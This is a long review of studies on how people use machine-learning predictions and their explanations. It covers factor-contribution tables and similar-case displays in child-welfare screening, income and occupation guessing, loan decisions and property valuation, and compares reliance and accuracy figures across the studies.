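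The screeners were probably less likely to follow wrong scores because they had other information. They had heard the call or read the account of it, and they could open the family's records, so they had grounds to set aside a score that did not fit. This protection is only partial, because they still followed some wrong scores. It also depends on screeners having time to read the records, and one of the main reasons to use a score is to save that time.

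The screen also didn't show screeners what had gone wrong. Suppose the system loses a family's past referrals and gives a score of 6 instead of 16. A screener who knows the family may sense that 6 is too low, but she can't tell whether the data is wrong or the model just rates the family's risk differently than she does. If the screen had shown "past referrals: 0" under the score, she could have checked that against the file.

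## Child-protection screening with factor lists and similar cases

A screener who doubts a score could check it more easily if the interface showed what went into it. Researchers from MIT spent about a year working on such an interface with 19 social workers and supervisors in Larimer County, Colorado. *Sibyl* (Zytek, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes the resulting displays, which accompany a 1-to-20 score for a child's risk of removal from home within two years. The score comes from a LASSO model with 461 factors. Rhema Vaithianathan, who led the introduction of the score in the county, is one of the paper's four authors.

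The researchers began in December 2019 by watching the screeners work without a score. Teams spent five to ten minutes on a referral, much of it weighing what they called risk factors, such as a violent adult in the home, against protective factors, such as a mother's efforts to keep that adult away from her children. The final discussion took only a minute or two, so an explanation would have to be quick to read.

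### Three teams with only a score

The researchers then held a simulated session by video call. Three teams each decided seven to nine real past referrals from the county, using the written account of the call, the ages of the people involved and the bare score. The researchers asked the teams afterwards how they had used the score and identified four difficulties.

The teams did not trust the model and tended to disregard a score that contradicted their intuition. One team, when asked whether a score had made them reconsider, said no, they were just surprised that it was so low.

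They also had no way to settle a disagreement with the model. Sometimes they ignored the score, and sometimes they tried to justify it using their own ideas of how the model worked. One team reviewed a family's history again to find out why the score was so high. The review may have been worthwhile, but nothing on the screen could confirm that the team had found the reason.

The third difficulty was the prediction target. As in Allegheny County, the teams had to decide about the current call, while the score estimated the chance of removal over two years. One team said they did not understand the score well enough to use it properly.

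Finally, they had ethical worries. One team thought the score could be dangerous if people looked only at the number and stopped thinking critically.

Zytek and colleagues expected a list of factor contributions to help with all four. The argument is strongest for the second, because a team can compare the list with its own reasons. It is weaker for the third, because a team can know what raised the estimated chance of removal without knowing how much that chance should matter today.

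### The factor table

The factor table has a row for each factor, with a short description, the child's value and a bar showing its SHAP contribution. Red bars point right for factors that raised the score, and blue bars point left for factors that lowered it. Screeners can sort or search the rows, or split them into two side-by-side tables, the way they already listed risk and protective factors in their own discussions.

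Data scientists call a contribution "positive" when it raises the prediction, but for a screener a rise in risk is bad news. The researchers therefore labelled the rows "risk factors" and "protective factors", in the screeners' own language. These labels removed that ambiguity but may have added another, because to a screener something protective helps keep a child safe, while a blue bar means only that the model's estimate is lower than it would be at the baseline.

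### Why screeners rejected the similar cases

Another display marked each of the child's referrals, investigations and removals on a timeline, with the timelines of similar children from past cases in rows below. A nearest-neighbour search found these children by giving every factor equal weight, even the many that had almost no effect on the score.

The screeners objected in principle to using similar cases. They said their profession discourages deciding a case by its resemblance to earlier ones, because this can lead to bias and self-fulfilling prophecies. Suppose the three most similar children all went into foster care, and a team that sees this sends an investigator to a family it would otherwise have left alone. If the visit leads to a removal, the child becomes another example for the next team. Removals also reflect the authorities' usual practices, so any bias in past decisions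 would look like evidence about the present family.

The researchers withdrew the timeline from decision-making and left it out of their formal study. County officials still thought it could help reviewers understand unusual predictions later, when the family is no longer waiting for a decision and there is time to read what happened in each case. The officials mentioned that people had already used similar cases to justify odd predictions. This is risky because a reviewer who sets out to defend the model can probably find a past case that fits.

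These were reactions to a mock-up, so they are not evidence that similar cases make screening worse. Opinion was more divided in Allegheny County, where Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (*Why Do I Care What's Similar?*, 2022) showed screeners and supervisors sketches of possible additions to their tool. One sketch showed the three most similar past cases and their outcomes. Of the nine people asked about it, six thought it would be at least somewhat useful, two did not, and one was unsure. Supporters thought it could make decisions more consistent or help them justify a recommendation. The strongest critic, a supervisor, asked, "Why do I care what's similar? It's not this case."

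That objection also applies to the score, which is based on what happened to many thousands of other families but shows none of them. One Allegheny screener wanted to see similar cases so she could compare what the tool predicted for them with what actually happened, and judge how far to trust it this time. For that, the screen would have to show both the old predictions and the known outcomes.

In a think-aloud study described in the next section, similar cases did help people who were guessing strangers' income and occupation, but those participants were not deciding whether to investigate a family.

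### What screeners and non-experts reported

The formal study of Sibyl had 13 screeners and 12 data or social scientists with no screening experience. They read up to seven real accounts of calls, with the names changed, and saw a score and four displays for each. After deciding whether to screen each case in, they answered questions about the score and the displays. The table shows the share of case analyses in which participants called each display helpful.

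| Display | What it shows | Screeners (73 analyses) | Non-experts (75 analyses) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor table | Each factor's contribution to this score | 91.8% | 90.7% |
| Sandbox | How the score changes if the user changes a factor | 16.4% | 22.6% |
| Factor distributions | Factor values and removal rates of past children with a given score | 20.5% | 8.0% |
| Factor importance | Which factors matter most to the model in general | 0% | 0% |

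Screeners clearly preferred the factor table, but it was also the page that opened first, and they are used to deciding quickly. MIT News' *Making machine learning more useful to high-stakes decision makers* reports the first figure as more than 90% of the screeners, but it is 67 of 73 case analyses, several of them by the same person.

The two groups differed more in how much they used the model. Non-experts reported using it "a lot" or "a great deal" in 46.4% of cases, compared with 15.6% for screeners. One non-expert did not understand a case at all and deferred to the model completely. Another used the score to justify screening a case out without going through the factors. So people who could not judge a case for themselves relied on the model even when an explanation was available. Nobody knew which decisions were right, so we cannot tell whether this was overreliance.

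The study did not measure decision quality. The factor data were synthetic, generated by a program that had learned the patterns in real records, so the cases had no real outcomes to check decisions against. All participants had the displays, so there was no comparison group with the score alone. At least one screener noticed discrepancies between the referral and the information in the tool, which synthetic data could easily produce.

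When the screeners explained why they trusted a prediction, the most common reason, given in 10 answers, was that the score agreed with their own view. Eight answers mentioned particular factors in the table, and eight mentioned the risk and protective factors in general. Another five referred to how many factors there were, such as "very few risk factors". The number of factors is a poor guide to risk, because one large contribution can outweigh ten small ones, and the number of rows in the table depends partly on how the developers divided up the data.

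In 2021 the researchers planned a further study to measure the effect on decisions in real cases. In the later papers described below, members of the group collected opinions or graded explanations instead. The Colorado trial dropped its explanation groups, so neither project shows whether a factor table helps screeners make better decisions.

### Misreadings and repairs

Several rows in the table described the model correctly and still confused people. Past referrals are a good example. Zytek told MIT News that three earlier referrals can lower a child's score, because the average child in the database may have far more. With an invented weight of +0.1 in log-odds per referral and an average of five, three referrals contribute

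0.1 × (3 − 5) = −0.2

and get a blue bar. Measured against a child with no referrals, the same three would contribute +0.3 and get a red one. In both cases the model treats each extra referral as a sign of higher risk. But a screener who finds three referrals among the "protective factors" may conclude that the model is broken and stop trusting it when it is working correctly.

One fix is to show the average beside the child's value, as in "three past referrals, compared with an average of five". The group took a step toward this in its later work on written explanations by giving the software each factor's average. Changing the baseline would be a more thorough fix, but it could also change every other contribution measured from it.

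Even with the right baseline, a count of referrals doesn't show why each one was made. An Allegheny screener told Kawakami and colleagues that a mother's fourth referral might concern the same incident as the first three, or come from neighbours who keep reporting each other. She wanted to see what the reports said, and a link from the row to the reports would let her do so.

Missing birth dates were harder to fix. One screener saw that two parents' missing dates of birth had considerably lowered a score and could not imagine how this was protective. Perhaps parents with incomplete records had had less contact with the agency, but the display didn't show why the score fell. *The Need for Interpretable Features* (Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues, 2022) uses this example to distinguish a factor that people can understand from a "meaningful" one, which they have reason to believe is related to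 the outcome. Better wording can't make a factor meaningful, so developers have to deal with the problem when they choose the factors. Dropping the factor might make the model less accurate, and keeping it in the model but hiding it from screeners would leave the explanation incomplete.

The "protective" column is also a poor guide to a family's strengths, and a clearer factor table would not fix that. An Allegheny supervisor complained that the tool counted a father's jail term from ten years ago but not the productive life he had led since. More broadly, *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026) reports that researchers have consistently found that child-welfare algorithms focus on a family's problems and neglect its strengths, and that they increasingly want to move away from such predictive models.

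Overlapping factors appeared to contradict each other. The model used the child's age as a number and also had a separate true-or-false factor for each age group. For a baby, "age: 0" might contribute −0.3 and "less than 1 year old: true" +0.8, so the same fact seems to make the child both safer and less safe. The researchers combined such factors into one row and added their contributions, for a total of +0.5 in this example.

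They also reworded the true-or-false factors, so "child has siblings: false" became "child does not have siblings". To shorten the table, they showed only the ten largest contributions by default, with a button for the rest. The shorter table is quicker to read but, as with the loan applicant's top three, the hidden factors can still add up to a large part of the score.

The sandbox let users change up to four factors and see the new score. In the interviews, screeners had asked for something like this to find out which changes in a child's circumstances would reduce the risk. They can't learn that from the sandbox, because the model learned associations, not causes. Changing "past court involvement" from yes to no might lower the score, but erasing a court record would not make the child safer. Screeners saw this danger too and suggested reserving the sandbox for supervisors reviewing past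 decisions.

The sandbox's second fault was that users could change a child's age without changing the age groups, so the same child could be listed as ten years old and under one. Combining the overlapping factors also fixed this.

Zytek and colleagues also suspected, but did not test, that the order of the rows could affect decisions. A table that starts with the largest reductions in risk may leave a different impression from one that starts with the largest increases, because people give too much weight to whatever is most recent or memorable. The side-by-side view at least puts the largest increases and reductions at the top.

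### Testing more readable factors

The 2022 paper concluded that most of the screeners' confusion and distrust came from the factors, not from the type of model or explanation. It draws on projects in five fields, including child welfare and heart surgery, and recommends translating factors back into terms that people use at work. For example, age groups should follow stages of development, such as infant, toddler and teenager. The paper also suggests combining referrals for physical, sexual and emotional abuse into one total to give screeners less to read, but a screener may care a great deal which kind of abuse the callers reported.

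In *Pyreal*, Zytek, Wang and colleagues (2023) present software that makes many of these translations automatically. They tested it with 94 people recruited online, using predictions about house prices and students' results. Each person saw five charts with readable factors for one topic and five with the model's own factors for the other, and rated each chart's usefulness from 1 to 5.

| Participants | Readable factors | Model's own factors |
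|---|---|---|
| Little data experience, no property experience (28) | 3.06 | 2.40 |
| More data experience, no property experience (36) | 2.73 | 3.01 |
| Worked in property, house-price charts only (30) | 2.88 | 2.72 |

The readable version helped people with little data experience most, as Zytek and colleagues had expected. These people had trouble with the original charts because the software had rescaled the numbers, and one asked what −0.58 bedrooms meant. People with more data experience gave the readable version lower ratings. But when 20 new participants saw both versions side by side, even the more experienced ones chose the readable version in 61 of 80 comparisons, and those with little experience chose it in 110 of 120.

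These opinions about usefulness do not directly measure understanding. The comments give some indirect evidence of it, because people questioned the model's logic in seven comments on the readable charts and only one on the originals. One participant thought income had too much influence on the predicted house price, which is a hard criticism to make without understanding the chart. Even with readable factors, some property workers thought each prediction was for one house rather than a whole block, and one could not see why a house would have 190 bedrooms.

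The group also used Pyreal to produce factor tables for child-welfare screeners, but the paper reports no measurements of how the screeners used them.

Adding up the contributions of combined factors works for a linear model like the one behind Sibyl. When a model depends on combinations of factors, though, the sum can differ from the contribution those factors would get if they were treated as one. Suppose that a prediction rises by 1 only when three factors occur together. Each has a Shapley value of 1/3, so adding two of them gives 2/3. If the software treats those two as a single factor from the start, only two factors share the rise, and the combined factor gets 1/2. Zytek and colleagues leave to future work a formal check of the fidelity of such translated explanations.

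### Turning contributions into prose

The group next tried replacing the chart with a few sentences. In *LLMs for XAI*, Zytek, Pidò and Veeramachaneni (2024) gave SHAP contributions to the language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and asked for a short written explanation. They showed 20 people the best-rated texts and bar charts of the same contributions. Twelve people preferred the texts, four the charts, and four had no preference.

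Participants also rated the prose higher than the charts on whether it helped them know when to trust the algorithm (3.86 versus 3.09 out of 5). The pilot did not test whether they could tell when to trust it, because they never had to make a decision or identify a wrong prediction. A fluent paragraph could raise confidence in a wrong prediction as easily as in a correct one.

In *Explingo*, Zytek, Pido and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4o both to write the explanations and to grade them. With only basic instructions, the explanations got a perfect 4 for accuracy but read stiffly. Adding one handwritten example raised the style grade from 2.5 to 3.6 but lowered accuracy to 3.3. Using one handwritten example and three that the grader had approved raised accuracy to 3.8. Newer models would probably make fewer mistakes.

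Some of the low grades were doubtful. The grader gave zero for accuracy to a set of texts that described computer files as "larger", possibly because it had no information about normal file sizes. Zytek and colleagues suggest supplying averages or fuller distributions, which would also help explain why three referrals can lower a score.

Accurate sentences that mislead are a harder problem. The group planned a separate grade for explanations that were "accurate but misleading", but dropped it because neither people nor language models could apply it consistently. A sentence stating that a child's three past referrals lowered her risk score could therefore get full marks for accuracy, even though it would mislead a screener in the same way as the blue bar.

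Prose can also add reasons that the contributions don't contain. Zytek and colleagues propose that future versions explain why a factor might matter. For example, if the model values a house more highly because it was built in 1930, the text could say that older houses have better building materials. *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (2026) includes a prompt for this kind of interpretation, using outside knowledge where possible. A language model could easily write a plausible reason why the missing birth dates matter, and a screener who had rightly been puzzled by the blue bar might accept it.

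*An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) includes a prompt that could help with this. It instructs a language model to identify the assumption behind each factor in a written explanation and restate it as a general, checkable claim. For the birth dates, the claim might be that parents with incomplete records have had less contact with the agency, which staff could check against the files.

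## Guessing income and occupation with weighted factors or two similar people

Guessing a stranger's income matters far less than screening a report of child abuse, but researchers can check each guess against the real answer, which they couldn't do with the Sibyl study's synthetic cases. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023) used such guesses to compare two kinds of explanation, factor lists and similar cases. The 26 participants thought aloud so that the researchers could learn why they followed or overruled the model.

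### Sixteen strangers, judged twice

Thirteen participants saw nine facts about each person from 2018 US census data, including age, education, occupation and weekly hours, and guessed whether the person earned more than $50,000 a year. The other thirteen read short online biographies and guessed each person's occupation from five options: psychologist, physician, surgeon, teacher and professor. Both models were random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. The income model was right on 80.8% of new cases and the occupation model on 75.4%.

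After five practice items, each participant judged 16 people without seeing the model's answer. They then judged the same 16 again in a new order, with the model's answer on the screen. The screen also showed factor contributions from LIME for eight of the people and two similar people for each of the other eight, and the order of these two displays was random.

In the income task, bars showed the contributions, pointing right for a higher income and left for a lower one. In the biographies, red and blue shading marked the words that counted most for and against the model's answer. The similar people were the two nearest neighbours in the model's training data. The screen showed each neighbour's details, the model's prediction for that neighbour, and the neighbour's actual income or occupation. The model's answer for the person in question was a label, such as "teacher", with no probability.

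Chen and colleagues deliberately included more of the model's errors than a user would normally see. The model was right for 10 of the 16 people each participant saw, or 62.5%.

| Correct answers | Participant alone | With factors | With two similar people | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 61.1% | 60.6% | 71.1% | 62.5% |
| Occupation | 60.0% | 64.4% | 71.2% | 62.5% |

Participants shown two similar people beat both their own unaided score and the model's, a result called complementary performance. Copying the nearest neighbour's known outcome would have scored 63% on income and 60% on occupation, so copying does not explain their scores. The improvement over working alone was marginally significant for income (p = 0.07) and significant for occupation (p = 0.04). Factor lists made no significant difference in either task. Chen and colleagues call these tests exploratory and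 ask readers to look at the trends instead of the p-values.

Their detailed counts allow a comparison of the decisions where the model was right with those where it was wrong:

| Correct answers | Alone | With factors | With two similar people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, model right | 73% | 86% | 91% |
| Income, model wrong | 41% | 18% | 38% |
| Occupation, model right | 68% | 89% | 85% |
| Occupation, model wrong | 47% | 23% | 49% |

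Both displays came with the model's answer, and people moved towards that answer when it was right. When shown factor lists, they also moved towards it when it was wrong, which is overreliance, and they caught fewer than half as many of the model's errors as they had caught alone. When shown similar people, they caught about as many as they had alone.

### How people came to override the model

In the recordings, Chen and colleagues found three ways participants came to reject a prediction. One was by having a strong view of the answer. For example, a participant who knew something about trucking was sure that drivers who haul private goods earn well, and ignored a prediction that contradicted this.

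Participants also used their knowledge of the factors to find fault with the explanation. One saw that the shading in a biography marked "university" but not "adjunct", and took this as a sign that the person was not really a professor. When shown similar people, participants used the same sort of knowledge to judge whether those people were comparable. One thought the difference between an associate's and a bachelor's degree could matter at the person's age.

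Participants could also notice signs that the model was unreliable for this person. Most noticed when the model had been wrong about the similar people. A few looking at factor lists noticed when the contributions pointed about equally in both directions. Some, mainly those with machine learning experience, also discounted predictions in which gender had a large weight.

All three routes can also lead someone to reject a correct prediction. The recordings don't show how much each route contributed, because people often used more than one at once.

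Factor lists seem to have weakened participants' own views. Participants more often said they had little sense of the answer when they saw a factor list. The display shaded the text of the biography itself, and one participant said it led them to "scan the pink, scan the blue" instead of reading more. In 18 decisions across the two tasks, a participant who had answered correctly on their own followed a wrong prediction that came with factors. In eight of these, the participant said they had only a weak sense of the answer, and in six they agreed with the explanation. In the other four, they followed the model even though they disagreed with the explanation.

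Precise weights also gave people details to object to. In 6 of the 95 decisions where the participant's first answer and the model were both right, the participant switched to a wrong answer after seeing the factors, usually because they disagreed with a detail, such as a weight for occupation that seemed too low. When participants saw similar people instead, nobody made this mistake in 88 such decisions.

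### The warning in the neighbours' outcomes

The obvious explanation for the better results is that people find it natural to reason from similar cases. The counts suggest something more specific:

| Model's record on the two similar people | Model right about the present person | Model wrong about the present person | Participant correct when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income: right about both | 49 | 17 | 3 of 17 |
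| Income: wrong about one | 16 | 9 | 1 of 9 |
| Income: wrong about both | 0 | 13 | 11 of 13 |
| Occupation: right about both | 44 | 16 | 6 of 16 |
| Occupation: wrong about one | 21 | 13 | 4 of 13 |
| Occupation: wrong about both | 0 | 10 | 9 of 10 |

In this experiment, the model was wrong whenever both neighbours were mistaken. For income, this happened in 13 of the 39 decisions where the model was wrong and in none of the 65 where it was right. For occupation, it happened in 10 of the 39 wrong decisions and none of the 65 right ones.

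Participants heeded the warning nearly every time. Without it, they overcame the model's income errors in only 4 of 26 decisions, no better than the 7 of 39 with factor lists. For occupation, they overcame errors in 10 of 29 decisions without the warning and 9 of 39 with factor lists, so similar biographies may have helped a little apart from the warning.

The participants' first answers are evidence against the possibility that the model's mistakes were more obvious in the cases that carried the warning. In eight decisions with two mistaken neighbours, the model was wrong and the participant had also been wrong when working alone, yet seven of the eight ended with the right answer. When both had been wrong and there was no such warning, only 3 of 32 decisions ended with the right answer.

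The warning was so reliable that participants would have guessed income more accurately by always accepting the model's answer except when it had been wrong about both neighbours. That rule would have been right in 78 of 104 decisions (75%), while the participants, who could also read the profiles and use their own knowledge, were right in 71%.

The known outcomes therefore helped participants most. If the screen had shown only the model's predictions for the two neighbours, participants could not have seen that those predictions were wrong. Choosing neighbours by similarity also mattered, because a model that fails on one person often fails on others like them. Participants would have learned much less from a mistake about a random stranger.

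A single mistaken neighbour appeared in about a quarter of the income decisions and a third of the occupation decisions whether the model was right or wrong, so it gave no warning of a model error. People still reacted to it. In 18 income decisions, the participant had been wrong alone and the model was right. Participants switched to the right answer in all 12 of these decisions with two correct neighbours, but in none of the 6 with one mistaken neighbour. Two correct neighbours could also mislead people. They accompanied 17 of the model's 39 income errors, and participants caught only three of those 17.

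Beyond the warning, the neighbours' biographies taught participants what to look for in four decisions where they correctly overrode the model. In one, the model had answered "teacher", but the participant noticed that the biography mentioned sophisticated art venues, as did those of two professors.

Factor lists also contained a warning, but hardly anyone used it. Chen and colleagues called a list nearly balanced when the gap between its total positive and total negative contributions was in the smallest quarter. They found nearly balanced lists with 20 of the 39 wrong income predictions and 13 of the 65 correct ones. For occupation, the figures were 21 of 39 and 10 of 65. Nearly balanced lists flagged more of the errors than the mistaken neighbours did, but they also gave some false alarms. When a nearly balanced list accompanied an error, participants answered correctly in only 4 of the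 20 income decisions and 5 of the 21 occupation decisions.

Bars or shades of red and blue are hard to add up by eye, but it is easy to see when a similar person's prediction and known outcome disagree. A single number, such as a probability close to 50%, might have given participants much the same warning as a balanced list of factors, and some of them asked for a confidence figure.

How useful the neighbours are as a warning also depends on where they come from. Chen and colleagues took them from the training data, on which models usually make fewer mistakes than on new cases. If a model fitted its training data perfectly, it would be right about every neighbour, and the screen would look reassuring however badly the model did on new people. A designer could avoid this by drawing the neighbours from past cases that the model was not trained on.

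### How much weight the result can bear

Chen and colleagues studied only 26 people, recruited through Twitter and the message boards of a large technology company. Nearly three-quarters had graduate degrees, and 42% considered themselves experts in machine learning. They may have been quicker than a loan officer or social worker to see what the model's mistake on a similar person implies. Thinking aloud may also have made them consider the displays more carefully than they otherwise would have.

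The counts may come from very few distinct items. If everyone on a task judged the same 16 people, the model made only six different errors, and about two of them would account for all 13 double warnings in the income task. The absence of false warnings would also be based on only ten correct predictions, so the actual false-warning rate could still be as high as about one in four.

Participants also judged every item without the model before they saw it with the model, so some of the improvement could come from practice or a second look. Many did not notice that the items were repeated. The comparison between the two displays is more reliable because participants saw them in random order.

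A larger gap in the design is that no one saw the model's label without an explanation. The experiment can show that showing similar people worked better than listing factors, but not that either worked better than the label alone. Some of the drop in error-catching with factor lists could come from the label itself, which people tend to follow.

The oversampled errors matter most for the claim of complementary performance. The income model is normally wrong 19.2% of the time, not 37.5%. Suppose people respond to right and wrong predictions just as they did in the experiment. With similar people on the screen, their accuracy on ordinary income cases would be

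0.808 × (59/65) + 0.192 × (15/39) = 0.81

where 59/65 and 15/39 are the shares they answered correctly when the model was right and wrong. The model alone also scores 81%. For occupation the same calculation gives 76% for person and model together and 75% for the model alone. Factor lists would leave people at about 73% on both tasks. Similar people keep their lead over factor lists, but the pair no longer clearly beats the model.

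Chen and colleagues suggest that seeing similar people is especially useful to those who know little about the task, because they need no expertise to understand that the model was wrong about a similar person. They cite the five participants who scored lowest when working alone, whose scores rose from 43.8% to 52.5% when they saw similar people. But people chosen for low scores tend to do better the next time anyway, and the 52.5% comes from only 40 decisions.

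Participants' preferences did not predict their performance. Eleven participants preferred the factor lists, ten preferred the similar people and five had no preference. Seven of the eleven who preferred the factor lists had done better with the similar people.

### When the screen leaves out the model's mistakes

Two years earlier, in *Are Explanations Helpful?*, Wang and Yin (2021) had tested far more people and come to a less favourable view of similar cases. In one experiment, 782 participants predicted whether defendants would reoffend within two years. In another, 561 predicted whether an area of forest was mainly spruce or fir. Each participant judged 32 cases, answering both before and after seeing the model's prediction.

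Participants saw either no explanation or one of four kinds: the factors that mattered to the model in general, the factors that mattered to the current prediction, a pair of nearest neighbours, or a counterfactual, which shows what change in the inputs would have reversed the prediction. Wang and Yin wanted to know whether each kind helped people understand the model, recognise its uncertainty, and trust it to the right degree.

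Chen and colleagues report that the nearest neighbours did worse than the factor displays at helping people follow the model's predictions when they were right and reject them when they were wrong. The results also varied with the task. In a pilot, 83% of participants said they knew more about reoffending than about forests, and Wang and Yin concluded that an explanation's value depends heavily on how much people know about the subject.

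The two teams used the same name for quite different displays. Wang and Yin showed only neighbours whose outcomes the model had predicted correctly. They always picked one with the same predicted outcome as the present case and one with the opposite predicted outcome.

That choice left out the model's mistakes, so participants couldn't see where the model tends to fail, which had helped Chen and colleagues' participants a great deal. It also made the pair of known outcomes uninformative, because participants always saw one past defendant who had reoffended and one who had not, whatever the present defendant's risk. The only clue left was which of the two looked more like the present defendant. Chen and colleagues suspect that requiring opposite predictions also made the neighbours less similar.

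This is a plausible account of the conflict, but neither team tested both displays on the same task. The experiments also had different participants, who made different decisions. To interpret a report that "example-based explanations" helped or failed, readers need to know whether the examples came with known outcomes and included the model's errors.

### Similar loans without their outcomes

A later experiment removed the outcomes. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions*, asked 288 people to accept or reject eight loan applications, after eight practice applications. One group worked without a model. Another saw the model's prediction, its confidence and its usual accuracy of 83%. Four more groups saw the same information plus a different type of explanation each: three similar applications, SHAP contributions, an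 if-then rule, or three altered versions of the application that would have changed the prediction.

Participants saw whether the model would have accepted three similar applicants, but not whether those predictions were correct. This display had no measurable effect on their accuracy, how often they followed the model, or how hard they found the task.

That is what one would expect if known outcomes were mainly responsible for the earlier experiment's result, but it supports that explanation only indirectly. These participants had little experience with loans, and they also saw a confidence figure. A high figure multiplied the odds that a participant would follow the model by about 3.4.

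The factor lists did no better, although Cau and Spano had predicted that they would produce the highest accuracy. The result (p = 0.035) missed the 0.01 threshold they had set to allow for testing several hypotheses. The altered applications came closest (p = 0.015), although people found them harder to understand than the factor lists. Across the eight loans, participants averaged about 52% correct, while the model scored 62.5%. When the model confidently recommended accepting one bad loan, 85% of participants agreed.

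Cau and Spano also measured need for cognition, a personality trait reflecting how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. Participants who scored higher on it were no more accurate than the others and found the task no easier.

*The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all* (Cau and Spano, 2025) complicates this. It reanalyzed some of the loan data together with data from a job-screening experiment, for a total of 242 people. When a prediction was wrong and had low confidence, factor lists made people with a low need for cognition less likely to copy the error than rules or more general summaries of the model did. They made people with a high need for cognition more likely to copy it.

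Perhaps people who enjoy thinking reason their way to a wrong answer when they have more information. But the finding comes from only 133 decisions (p = 0.041) and partly reuses data from the loan experiment, so it is too weak to justify showing people different screens based on their personality.

### Explanations that people barely read

All these comparisons assume that people read the explanation. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, dropped that assumption after looking at their data. Their 283 participants predicted whether Portuguese university students would graduate or drop out. For each of 15 students, they gave a first answer, saw the model's suggestion and then gave a final answer. Some participants saw no explanation, and the rest saw the factor contributions as coloured highlights in the student's data, a bar chart or text.

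Participants spent less than five seconds on this step in 44.8% of cases. The researchers also hid an instruction in one explanation, telling people to choose the answer that the data did not support, and 87% of those tested missed it.

That figure overstates how inattentive people were. The instruction appeared with the easiest student in the set, and the model agreed with everyone's first answer, so people had little reason to read on. People generally spent about half as long on their final answer when the model agreed with them as when it disagreed. An explanation may therefore get little attention when the person and the model make the same mistake. The mistaken neighbours in Chen and colleagues' study were most useful in those cases.

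When Spillner and colleagues' participants disagreed with the model, they switched to its answer 48% of the time if it was right and 34% of the time if it was wrong. So they had a limited ability to tell good advice from bad. Their accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3%, about the same as the model's 73%.

Compared with no explanation, text multiplied the odds of switching by about 6.5 and bar charts by about 4.9, although both estimates are very imprecise. Among participants with no experience of AI, those who read text switched almost as often when the model was wrong (73% of the time) as when it was right (77%).

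The study's design may explain part of this. The groups with text and bar charts took part in a later round, in which a real model made the suggestions. In the first round, the researchers had written the suggestions in advance and worked out matching explanations afterwards. The text group and the group with no explanation therefore also differed in where their advice came from.

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, made written explanations harder to skip by showing them word by word and preventing participants from answering until the text had finished. The 320 participants judged either whether someone's income was above a threshold or whether a student would pass a course. The language model GPT-4o made the predictions and wrote the explanations, which were neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive.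 Unlike Chen and colleagues, the researchers included a group that saw only the prediction.

People followed the model more often with a neutral explanation than with the prediction alone (p = 0.03), but they were no more accurate. The persuasive versions did not improve accuracy either. The extremely persuasive text slowed people down but did not make them follow the model more often than the neutral text did.

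Following a usually correct model more often should make people more accurate, but an exploratory analysis suggests that much of the increase came when the model was wrong. Participants who saw only the prediction followed it noticeably more often when it was correct than when it was wrong. With explanations, participants followed wrong predictions more often, and the increase was at least as large as for correct ones.

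## Valuing property with feature effects or comparable sales

Property valuers already work from similar cases with known outcomes. They find a few similar houses that sold recently, called comparables, and adjust each sale price for how that house differs from the one they are valuing. Fannie Mae, which buys mortgages from US lenders, sets rules for the appraisals behind those loans. Its *B4-1.3-07, Sales Comparison Approach Section of the Appraisal Report* (2014) tells appraisers to look for any differences that could affect value. Fannie Mae requires at least three completed sales, and accepts less similar ones if they are the best available and the appraiser explains why.

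Suppose a comparable sold for $500,000. The house being valued has one more bathroom, which adds $20,000, and is ten years older, which takes off $15,000. This sale therefore implies a value of

$500,000 + $20,000 − $15,000 = $505,000

A plain list of similar houses would show the price, the extra bathroom and the ten years, but not how much each difference affects the value. If a bathroom were worth $5,000 and ten years of age cost $40,000, the same sale would imply a value of $465,000. The adjustments also make the sales easier to compare. A second house that sold for $560,000 seems to conflict with the first until the valuer subtracts $48,000 for its extra floor space, which leaves $512,000.

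Fannie Mae's *Market Condition Adjustments* (2025) describes a further adjustment for market changes since each comparable's contract date.

### Seeing a model's weights

A designer could supply the missing amounts by showing the weights of a pricing model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated apartment prices on New York's Upper West Side. The simpler of their two models was

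price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

One model used six more factors than the other. All participants saw the same eight facts about each apartment and the model's prediction, and some also saw the model's weights. The two models gave the same rounded predictions for all the typical apartments.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants, about a fifth of whom worked without a model. The others practised on ten apartments and then judged twelve more. For each, they guessed the model's prediction, saw it and then estimated the price themselves.

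People who saw the two-factor model's weights were the best at guessing its predictions, while those who saw all eight weights of the larger model did worse than people who saw no weights. But people who saw the two-factor model's weights did not follow it more closely than others followed the eight-factor model with its weights hidden (p = 0.5). On typical apartments, people with a model were more accurate than people without one, but they would have been more accurate still if they had copied the model's predictions.

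The last two apartments were unusual. One was invented, with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet, and the small model priced it at about $1.5 million. The model would have predicted $816,000 with one bathroom, so the two extra bathrooms added about $700,000. People who could see the model's weights gave estimates closer to the inflated price than people who could not (p = 0.003). A second experiment, with 750 people and prices scaled down to a tenth, gave the same result.

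People could have spotted this mistake from the weights, which the researchers had used to design the odd apartment. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the extra numbers distracted people from the apartment's unusual features, and their later experiments support this. When 1,000 new participants estimated every price before they met the model, those who then saw the weights did about as well on the odd apartments as those who did not. In the last experiment, with 800 people, a message in red pointed out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The message moved estimates further from the model's price, and the disadvantage of seeing the weights largely disappeared. To give such a warning outside an experiment, software would first have to recognise which homes are unusual.

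### Factor contributions for one house

A factor list is specific to one house, unlike a model's weights. In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) asked 421 people to guess the prices of 12 houses in Ames, Iowa, and then revise their guesses with a model's help. They disguised two of the six factors as "Feature X" and "Feature Y", so one of their two models could use information that the participants could not.

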